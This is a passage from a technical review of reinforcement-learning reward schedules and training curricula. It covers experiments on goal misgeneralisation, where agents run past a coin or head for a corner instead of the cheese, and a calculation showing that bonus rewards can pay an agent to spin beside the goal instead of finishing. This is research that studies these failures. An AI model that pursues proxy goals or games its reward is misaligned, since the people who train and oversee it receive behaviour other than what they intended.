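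Park and colleagues replayed one fixed walk through the playroom to agents saved at different points in training and measured the distances between each agent's internal memory states at different moments of the walk. The distances fell fastest after a switch from sparse to dense rewards, which they interpret as the representation settling. But smaller distances could also mean that the agent distinguishes those moments less well, which would be closer to the loss of effective rank that often accompanies lost plasticity.

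### Letting evolution write the schedule

A person chose the order and the switch times in these studies. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left both to an evolutionary search. The agent always gets its full task reward, and on top of that a small, changing mixture of three others:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 0.003\,\big[w_A(t)\,r_{\text{agency}} + w_N(t)\,r_{\text{novelty}} + w_R(t)\,r_{\text{reactivity}}\big]$$

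The weights depend on $t$, how far training has got. Each extra reward imitates a phase of human development:

| Extra reward | Amount before weighting | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1 if the move changed the agent's position, direction or load, otherwise 0 | newborns discovering that their actions have effects |
| Novelty | $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ counts visits to the situation | infants' attraction to new things |
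| Reactivity | $1 - d/d_{\max}$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal and $d_{\max}$ the largest distance in the grid | adolescents' strong response to rewards |

Novelty is an intrinsic reward, but it is simpler than the virtual chicks' curiosity because it is based on visit counts rather than on predicting pictures. The novelty reward shrinks with repeated visits, from 0.5 on the fourth to 0.1 on the hundredth, while the agency reward does not shrink.

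A schedule sets each weight at five evenly spaced points in training and joins them with straight lines, so fifteen numbers define it. The search could set each weight anywhere from roughly 0 to 10. It started with 12 schedules, trained a PPO agent from scratch on each, and scored the agent only by its average task reward over 50 episodes. It then bred new schedules from the high-scoring ones for 15 generations.

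Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba compared four search algorithms. CMA-ES and xNES sample candidate schedules from a normal distribution and shift it towards the better ones. DE and L-SHADE build candidates by adding the difference between two existing schedules to a third. Every search used a single seed, and the winning schedule was then used to train ten agents with different seeds.

The two tasks come from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a target square. In KeyCorridor, it has to get a key from another room before it can unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. The average returns were:

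| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Task reward alone | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Developmental (agency, novelty, reactivity) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reversed (reactivity, novelty, agency) | 0.000 | 0.628 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The best evolved schedule beat the plain task reward in both tasks, by margins that ten runs may be too few to confirm. With DE and L-SHADE on KeyCorridor, seven of the ten agents scored zero. All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest of the three weights, whereas the order modelled on human development begins with agency. On DoorKey, three of the four schedules also ended with novelty as the largest weight, while the L-SHADE schedule switched to reactivity for the last third of training.

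Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba concludes that the advantage must come from changing the weights over time, because equal weights failed, and that the developmental order interferes with learning, because it also failed. The order of motives that evolution produced is apparently not the best one for these agents.

### Could the extra rewards pay an agent to delay?

Every success earns at least 0.1, so an average of 0.000 means that practically no test episode succeeded, even though agents could learn these tasks from the task reward alone. Another possible explanation is that the extra rewards made finishing the task no longer the best policy. They aren't potential-based, so the theorem doesn't rule this out.

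The paper doesn't check this, but its formulas allow a new calculation. Suppose a DoorKey agent stands one step from the target on move 20, and the limit is 360 moves, MiniGrid's default for this maze. Stepping onto the target earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9 × 20/360 = 0.95. The agent could instead turn on the spot for the remaining 340 moves. Each turn earns the full agency reward because it changes the agent's direction, and a reactivity reward of about 0.9 because the agent is next to the target. The novelty reward soon shrinks to almost nothing and can be left out. If all the weights equal $w$, each turn earns 0.003 × 1.9 × $w$ = 0.0057$w$.

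| | No discounting | Discount of 0.99, as in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward lost by not finishing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Number of immediate rewards that 340 later ones are worth | 340 | 96 |
| Reward per turn at which turning wins | 0.0028 | 0.0099 |
| Equal weight $w$ at which turning wins | 0.49 | 1.74 |

With weights of one third each, finishing earns more than turning, whether or not the agent discounts future reward. With weights of 1, turning earns more only if the agent doesn't discount. With weights of 2, turning earns more either way, and the agent does best by standing beside the target and turning until time runs out. The paper doesn't give the size of the hand-written weights, so the calculation can't show that this happened. It does show that the size of the weights alone can produce a score of zero, whatever their order.

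Other work on the same family of mazes supports the general point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) analyses an exploration bonus in a larger DoorKey maze and finds that it can change which policies are optimal if the bonus and the discount factor are both high enough. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), converting such a bonus to a potential-based form sped up learning and improved the final policy. Reactivity would be easy to convert by using closeness to the target as the potential. Standing still beside the target would then earn a slightly negative reward, because $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ is negative when the potential stays the same.

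Small weights could also cause failure before the agent has ever reached the target. Reactivity depends on straight-line distance, ignoring walls, so an agent that hasn't yet opened the door gets more of it by staying against the dividing wall than by fetching the key. Common versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch of experience, so until the first success even a bonus of 0.003 per move can drive full-sized updates. Watching the failed agents would help separate the two explanations. If they spin next to the target, they have learned a proxy goal, but if they are stuck behind the wall, they never learned the task.

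The comparison with equal weights doesn't isolate timing, because the evolved schedules differ from equal weights in both the size of the weights and how they change. Separating the two effects would require holding the weights constant at the average level of an evolved schedule, and running the developmental order at several strengths. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba notes that on KeyCorridor, CMA-ES and xNES gave the extra rewards lower weights than DE and L-SHADE did, and suggests that these smaller weights are why their agents did better across seeds.

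The KeyCorridor schedules are also poor evidence about timing. The best one came from the initial set, and no later generation improved on it. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba also describes the CMA-ES and xNES schedules for this task as identical, although one scored 0.902 and the other 0.755. The published curves show only each reward's share of the total, so the rewards in the two schedules may differ in absolute size. If they don't, a gap of 0.147 can arise by chance, which is larger than the best schedule's lead in either task.

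The calculation also suggests a reason for novelty's dominance that has little to do with development. Even at the maximum weight of 10, the novelty bonus is 0.03 for a first visit and less than 0.0099 from the tenth visit on, so it soon becomes too small to make lingering worthwhile. The agency bonus never shrinks, and neither does the reactivity bonus for an agent that stays put. A search that scores agents by task reward would favour the bonus that does the least harm at a high weight, so novelty may come first partly because it is the safest of the three.

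### A reward learned from comparisons

In all these schedules a designer wrote the reward formulas. *Preference-based* reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a network, the reward model, which learns from people's judgements. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The model gives every move a reward, and its predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

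$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the total rewards it assigns to the clips. With totals of 1 and 2, $P$ is 0.73. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the judgements. The agent meanwhile trains on the model's rewards, so its reward changes throughout training even though nobody has written a schedule.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, argue that many comparisons between clips are wasted on tasks with several steps. To open a window, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the arm approaching and the other shows it pulling, a person's choice between them reveals little about how to approach or how to pull. In their study, people shown pairs of clips from expert runs tended to prefer whichever clip came later in the task.

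In a simplified model with 100 steps and five possible actions at each, the agent needs to learn only which action is best at each step. Of the 124,750 possible pairs of actions, 1,000 belong to the same step, so fewer than 1% of randomly chosen comparisons would directly help it choose between actions at a step.

STAIR therefore looks for clips from the same part of the task, without a person having to define the parts. It uses a *temporal distance*, which is small if the agent's current policy easily gets from situation $x$ to situation $y$:

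$$d(x, y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the discounted probability of being in $y$ at some later time after starting from $x$. If this probability is 0.2 starting from $y$ itself and 0.1 starting from $x$, the distance is log 2, or about 0.7. If the probability starting from $x$ is instead 0.02, the distance is about 2.3. A network learns these distances by giving high scores to pairs of situations from the same run and low scores to pairs from different runs. The distance between two clips is the average of the four distances that pair the start or end of one clip with the start or end of the other.

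STAIR then combines closeness with uncertainty. It trains several reward models and gives each candidate pair the score

$$I = (c_1 - d_{\text{clips}})(c_2 + u)$$

where $u$ is how much the reward models disagree about the pair, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and both measures run from 0 to 1. Let $c_1$ be 1 and $c_2$ be 0.5. A pair at distance 0.1 with a disagreement of 0.4 scores 0.81. A pair at distance 0.8 scores only 0.28 even if the disagreement is 0.9, so STAIR asks about the closer pair.

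As the agent improves, it reaches new situations and travels between old ones more easily, so the distances change and STAIR has to relearn them. Its performance dropped when Luan and colleagues updated the distances less often. On a task where the arm opens a door, they compared STAIR with PEBBLE, an earlier method that chooses clips by disagreement alone:

| Number of comparisons | Success with STAIR | Success with PEBBLE |
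|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

In these tests, the comparisons were labeled by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true task reward. People took part only in side experiments, and in one of these they judged STAIR's pairs to come from the same part of the task more often than PEBBLE's. Because the program's preferences never changed, the results show that choosing comparisons by stage helps a reward model recover a fixed reward from less feedback. The order of the questions mainly affected how quickly the model learned those preferences. STAIR also matched rival methods on running and walking tasks that have no obvious steps. Luan and colleagues suggest that it creates a curriculum there by introducing harder comparisons only once the agent gets far enough to produce them.

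Comparing clips only within a stage can't determine how much one stage is worth relative to another, because adding the same amount to every reward in a stage raises both clips' totals equally and leaves $P$ unchanged. This doesn't matter in the simplified model, where the agent moves on to the next step whatever it does, but a real arm can stay where it is. If the reward model gave more reward for holding the handle than for pulling it, the arm could collect more reward by never opening the window. STAIR favours same-stage pairs without excluding the rest, and its high success rates suggest that this didn't happen in the tasks tested.

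## Choosing the order and difficulty of training environments

An agent's training levels can determine what it learns to pursue, even if the reward formula never changes. A level is one version of a task, such as a maze with its own walls, starting square and goal position. If the goal is in the same corner of every maze, rewarding the agent for reaching the goal also rewards it for going to that corner.

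### How a task curriculum works

According to *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024), an automatic curriculum needs a way to encode tasks and a way to score them. The encoding is usually a short list of numbers, such as the density of walls and the position of the goal, so a program can make a new task by changing one of them. The score estimates how useful a task would be to the agent at that point in training, and it determines the order of the tasks. The agent trains on these *source tasks* to prepare for a *target task*, the one the designer cares about.

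The agent normally carries what it has learned from one task to the next by keeping its weights. Training on each source task starts from the policy learned on the previous one, and it can overwrite that policy as well as extend it.

In *unsupervised environment design*, a program (the teacher) picks levels while the agent (the student) trains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes this as a game in which the teacher maximises a score and the student maximises its return. If every level gets the same score, the teacher picks levels at random. Researchers call this *domain randomisation* and usually use it as the baseline.

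One common score depends on the agent's success rate $p$ on a level. The teacher picks levels in a middle band, say

$$0.1 \le p \le 0.9$$

or ranks them by $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Another is *learning progress*, the recent change in success:

$$\text{LP} = |\,p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{before}}\,|$$

The absolute value means that a level the agent is forgetting also scores highly. The third is *regret*, the best achievable return on level $\ell$ minus the return of the agent's policy $\pi$:

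$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

These scores can disagree sharply about an agent with the wrong goal. Take a mouse that earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese but has settled into always heading for the top left corner:

| Level | Success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Learning progress | Best return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes on the mouse's route | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
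| Cheese elsewhere, never on the mouse's route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third level shows the mouse's mistake most clearly, but the first two scores rate it the same as the impossible level below it. Regret ranks it highest because the formula includes the return a better policy could have earned. This is also regret's weakness, since finding the best return requires solving the level.

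### The coin and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on games where two features coincided, then tested them with those features separated. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still crossed the level skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end.

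This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills outside its training distribution but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would have a capability problem instead.

| Game | What coincided in training | Test | What the agents pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin and the right-hand end | coin in a random place | the right-hand end |
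| Maze I | the cheese and the top right corner | cheese in a random place | the corner |
| Maze II | yellow and a diagonal line | a yellow gem and a red line | the gem, 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | collecting keys and opening chests, with chests twice as common | keys twice as common | all the keys, before the last chests |

The agents had trained on 100,000 different levels. That variety taught them to cope with new layouts, but the coin was at the end of every level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of a level didn't ignore it completely, because they missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see coins would have.

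Agents can learn to rely on location even when it doesn't perfectly coincide with the goal. In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region surrounding one corner of the maze, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In Maze II, by contrast, the training reward fits the gem and the red line equally well. Its agents chose colour over shape, but shape had more influence in Brown and Young's mazes. The experiments used different networks and objects, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature agents prefer.

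In Keys and Chests, the agent needs one key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Keys beyond the number of chests are useless, but agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect them. Occasionally an agent tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy goal is easier to learn when it is achieved more often than the intended goal, or when it depends on simpler features.

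### Three kinds of value in one agent

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun critic's value estimates across 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. If the policy had been directed at the states the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

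The agent was rewarded for collecting coins and predicted the highest return at the wall, but it kept moving right. Walking on through the wall is weak evidence that it wanted to go right, since it may simply have had a habit of moving right that nothing in the unfamiliar image interrupted.

Langosco and colleagues propose separating goals from habits by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is heading for some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a 20 × 20 grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. However, the researchers had generated these paths by formula, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

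### When 1% of levels separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study what happens when levels that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short of the best return. Suppose 1% of the mouse's levels are distinguishing:

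| Policy | Return on the other 99% | Return on the 1% | Average return | Highest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it typically ends within 0.02 of the best average return, it could end with either of these policies. The general theorem, which assumes returns between 0 and 1, shows that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than this margin of error, some policy is near-optimal in training and yet perfectly pursues the proxy afterwards. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

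The alternative is to minimise the *maximum* expected regret:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels that an adversary chooses to maximize the policy's regret. Against the corner policy, the adversary would use only distinguishing levels, and the regret would be 1 instead of 0.01.

This objective provably rules out goal misgeneralisation. An ideal policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels. Its return is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible on any levels it encounters later. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of perfect.

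The guarantee assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Suppose some levels hide a prize behind one of two doors, with no clue as to which. A policy made for either version would earn 1 on it, but no single policy can get its regret below 0.5 on both. An adversary can keep choosing these levels, where regret is higher, so an agent with a regret of 0.4 in the cheese mazes would not be trained to improve there. The guarantee also assumes that the designer can generate the levels and that the reward is correct in the rare ones.

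A practical teacher approximates the adversary with a store of levels. *Robust prioritised level replay* sometimes samples new levels, lets the agent play them without training on them, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. At other times, it trains the agent on stored levels.

When 1% of mazes are distinguishing, domain randomisation gives the agent two or three of them in each batch of 256 throughout training. The replay teacher finds them at the same rate but keeps them, because a corner-seeking mouse fails there. About 1,600 batches of new mazes would contain enough distinguishing mazes to fill the whole store of 4,096, and the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used allow for roughly 12,000 such batches. As the mouse learns to follow the cheese, its regret on the stored mazes falls and others replace them.

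### Testing minimax regret in mazes

The experiments used mazes of 13 × 13 squares, which the agents received as stacks of yes/no grids, not as pixels. Cheese in the Corner matches the example above. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is a dish that normally sits under the cheese, and reaching either ends the episode. Six of the grids showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

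Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained PPO agents with domain randomisation, with replay, and with ACCEL, which also edits stored levels by changing walls or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but not from ordinary levels.

They ran both regret-based methods with two measures of regret. One subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it had achieved there. The other subtracted the same average from the true best return, which a program computed by solving the level. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

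| Game | Share that domain randomisation needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | all succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation |

ACCEL with exact regret worked well in all three games at every share above zero, even 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the regret-based versions. Agents that failed had learned the wrong goal rather than lacking skill, since they still did well on ordinary levels and, in distinguishing levels, competently reached the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

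Every method trained the agent on the same number of moves, 200 million in the cheese games, but the regret-based teachers also had it play extra levels just to score those levels. Going by the published settings, this tripled the agent's total experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore ran domain randomisation for 1.5 billion moves on Cheese on a Dish. The extra training gradually fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, it still didn't match most regret-based methods' results after 200 million moves, so extra experience alone doesn't explain their advantage in that game.

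It is less clear how much the timing of the levels mattered. The teachers raised the share of distinguishing levels, but domain randomisation also produced the right goal when the researchers raised that share by hand. Testing the effect of timing would require training on the same levels in shuffled order.

The way the agent observed the dish also affected how many distinguishing levels it needed. When the dish appeared in only one grid, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares of distinguishing levels. Showing the dish in more grids made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Similarly, an early sensory stage that makes a misleading cue stand out might increase the number of distinguishing levels an agent needs later.

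Some failures remained even with regret-based training. Replay can only repeat levels that have already been sampled, and at a share of 0.001%, the 12,000 batches would contain only about 31 distinguishing levels. When the share was zero, only a version of ACCEL whose edits could create distinguishing levels prevented misgeneralisation. The researchers also tested agents on 122 cheese positions in a single maze. Some agents failed to get the cheese in certain positions but succeeded in others.

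### Harder levels that still suit the proxy

A curriculum can get steadily harder without ever distinguishing the intended goal from another goal that leads to the same behavior. Suppose a designer trains a mouse to find cheese, starting with open mazes and adding walls each time its success rate passes 90%, but always puts the cheese in the corner. A mouse whose goal is to reach the corner will pass every stage, and as its navigation improves, it will get better at pursuing the wrong goal.

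Letting the teacher move the cheese helps only if the levels with moved cheese then score highly. Rules based on success rate favour these levels if the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by chance, but reject them if it never does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that such rules might reduce goal misgeneralisation, but that researchers hadn't tested this.

A teacher that simply chose the levels with the lowest return mostly stored mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. These made up about 80% of its store for most training mixtures, compared with 18% of ordinary random mazes, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

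### Source tasks that mislead

A source task can also teach something false about the target. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. At each moment, a hidden variable determines whether pushing the box onto the goal square earns 10 or −10. The box looks yellow when the push would earn 10 and blue when it would earn −10, so the agent should wait for yellow before making that push. The box is yellow a quarter of the time.

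A curriculum generator might try to simplify this by making the box permanently yellow. But that changes only the colour, not the hidden variable, so a push now earns on average

$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times (-10) = -5$$

The agent learns never to push, which is wrong when it returns to the real game and sees a yellow box. Li and colleagues tried four established generators that could change the colour, including one based on intermediate success rates and one based on learning progress. None taught the agent to deliver yellow boxes.

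Their remedy is a test for which features a generator may safely edit. A feature passes if, once we know what the agent sees and does, learning that the feature was edited tells us nothing more about later rewards. The starting positions of the agent and the box pass, but the colour fails. After Li and colleagues ruled out colour edits, all four generators produced agents that outperformed one trained directly on the target. They found the same pattern in a maze where the goal's colour shows when to step on it. Applying the test requires a diagram of what causes what in the environment, which a designer may not have.

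The coin experiments seem to support the opposite approach. Moving the coin helped because it broke the link between the reward and the right-hand end, which had merely coincided with it. Fixing the colour of the box also broke a link, but this ruined the training because the colour was the agent's only information about the reward. A designer who varies everything at random to remove proxies could therefore also remove cues that the agent needs.

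Training on a harmless source task can still undo what an agent learned from an earlier one. Li and colleagues give an example with two decisions, where each source task teaches the right rule for one decision and the wrong rule for the other. The agent's expected return in the target task is 0.55 after the first source task but 0.5 after the second, because the agent has overwritten the right rule it learned first. Alternating the tasks doesn't help. The solution is to work backwards, with each new task adding an earlier decision and preserving the right rule for every decision already covered. In Sokoban, the agent and the box start next to the goal square in the first task and a little further away in each later one.

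### Regret that can only be estimated

The poor result in Keys and Chests came from estimated regret. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the agent spends its time on keys and has never opened more than one chest. If it now opens one every time, its true regret is 2, ignoring discounting, but its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0 because one is also the most it has opened. The teacher then discards a level that would have corrected the agent. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to open all three by luck and show that a higher return was possible. The bias hurt ACCEL more than simple replay, apparently because ACCEL's edits gave the biased estimate more influence over the levels.

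Another common stand-in, *positive value loss*, counts only the occasions when the agent does better than the critic predicted, so it could miss a proxy goal completely. The CoinRun critic predicted a high return at the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin and gets nothing has done worse than predicted, so the level would score close to zero and be left out of the curriculum, even though it could help correct the proxy goal.

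Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose a new approximation, Maximised Negative Advantage, and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback on its choices. Together, these consistently outperformed existing methods. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* instead selects levels that the agent solves only intermittently. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, describe a teacher that designs levels from a compact description of the student's policy and uses synthetic data to reduce the number of real interactions. Such methods usually aim for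 higher scores on unfamiliar levels, and a test like the misplaced coin would be needed to show whether they also change the agent's goal.

An adaptive teacher also makes the agent's data less stable. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a loop in which the current levels determine what the agent learns, and the agent's behaviour then determines the next levels. Constantly changing data is one of the conditions that Klein and colleagues link to loss of plasticity. A teacher might therefore find the levels that expose a proxy goal only after the agent has lost too much plasticity to learn from them.

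## How goals learned in one stage carry over into the next

By the time a teacher finds levels that expose a proxy goal, the agent already has preferences. Training on those levels might replace the old preferences or add new ones beside them. Brown and Young studied this by training agents to reach one object, retraining them to reach another, and letting them choose between pairs of objects.

### One goal, then another

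Each goal in these mazes was a red, blue or black cross, plus, diamond or ring. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape, for 3 million moves. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million moves. They left blue out of the second stage because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the picture, so blue goals should have repeated the red results. Their first analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

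Another 190 agents trained with a *distractor* in the maze, an object they could see but that didn't affect the reward. Brown and Young used all 298 agents to build and test a model of how preferences form.

When the goal changed, an agent's score often dropped and then recovered quickly. In some sequences it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. But a second stage without distractors didn't teach the agent to give up its first goal. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses never saw a blue diamond in the second stage, so it couldn't learn that blue diamonds no longer earned a reward.

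The choice tests added one new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. Each agent went through 27,600 test episodes over the 276 pairs of objects. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or ran out of time.

### From choices to scores

The chess-like scores that Brown and Young used to summarise these choices follow the Elo system. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability that the agent reaches A rather than B is

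$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means the agent picks A 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points means 76%, and 400 means 91%.

The researchers treat reaching neither object as a third outcome to compare with reaching A or B. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. Leaving out one outcome at a time gives three comparisons: A beats B in 75% of cases, A beats "neither" in 75%, and B ties with "neither". The researchers then shift all the scores so that "neither" is zero. The agent tends not to pursue an object with a negative score, even when it has the time.

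Scores like these can describe an agent only if its choices are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning partly random, with odds that depend only on the difference between two scores. If such an agent picks crosses over rings by 3 to 1 and rings over diamonds by 2 to 1, the odds multiply, so it must pick crosses over diamonds by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses.

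Brown and Young checked this by fitting each agent's scores to three-quarters of its pairs (207) and predicting its choices for the other 69, repeating the process four times so that each quarter was held out once. Excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

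The agents had fairly consistent rankings, even though they had never been trained to rank anything. The 89.73% doesn't show where a ranking came from, since a network whose architecture favoured certain shapes regardless of its training would also have consistent scores. Connecting the rankings to training requires comparing agents with different training histories. To do this, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that share a feature. An agent's score for red, for example, is the average over the six red objects.

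### What was left after the second stage

Even after one stage, agents differed in which features of their goals they preferred. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on red diamonds had a strong preference for red and only a weak one for diamonds. Shape outweighed colour on average, but evidently not for every shape. Agents trained on black goals, which were the same colour as the walls, relied on shape.

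A second stage of training mostly added preferences to those from the first. The agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. To see whether this was typical, Brown and Young took each feature that appeared only in an agent's first goal and compared the agent with others whose training was the same except for that feature. For example, they compared an agent that had started with blue crosses with agents that had started with red or black ones. Preference scores for the first-stage feature were much higher in the agents that had trained on it, whether or not their two goals had a feature in common.

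Agents trained on more varied features pursued more of the test objects. Most objects had negative scores for most agents, but less so after longer and more varied training. A designer who expected the last stage alone to determine the goal would get an agent with several goals.

The results differ when the two goals share a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses far less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Its preference for red grew instead. Across all such sequences, the repeated feature scored higher than when it appeared only in the second goal, and the new feature scored much lower than when the two goals had nothing in common.

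Reversing the order of the goals can therefore change what an agent ends up valuing. The effect was clearest for crosses, which agents often valued much less when they were introduced in the second stage, alongside a feature the agents already knew, than when they came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature. The comparison between orders uses fewer agents than the other comparisons because blue was never a second goal, so only sequences in which each goal was red or black could be trained in both orders. That leaves 28 pairs of opposite sequences, and in 16 of them the two goals share a feature.

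### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of goals, without training the agent. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list $w$ of ten numbers, called latents, and simulates how training would change these numbers.

An object is a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for the features it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent is

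$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is a table of constants called the saliency matrix. It determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}$$

Simulated training increases the quantity

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

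The first term grows as the agent becomes more likely to reach the goal. The second is largest when $p$ is one half, so it acts as a bonus for randomness, like the one in PPO. The constant $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus.

The direction in which training pushes the latents comes from the chain rule. The slope of $h$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-v$, so $J$ changes with $p$ at the rate $1 - \tau v$. The probability changes with $v$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, and $v$ changes with $w$ in the direction $S^{T}\phi$. Multiplying the three gives

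$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\; p(1-p)\; S^{T}\phi$$

Throughout a stage, then, the latents move along a single line, the direction $S^T\phi$ set by that stage's goal. They stop when $1 - \tau v$ reaches zero, which happens when the goal is worth $1/\tau$. The factor $p(1-p)$ affects only how fast they get there. If a stage starts from latents $w_0$ and runs until they stop, they end at

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi$$

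The numerator is the gap between the value the goal should have and the value it already has. All the latents that give the goal a value of exactly $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, and training moves $w$ to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. The next stage starts from that point and projects onto the surface for the next goal. Each projection moves $w$ only as far as the new goal requires, so most of what the earlier stage did stays in place.

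### Two crosses in either order

In a simple case, $S$ is the identity matrix, so each feature has its own latent and all features are equally strong. All ten latents start at zero, and the target value $1/\tau$ is 2. The formula then reduces to adding half of the goal's shortfall to each of the goal's two features.

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
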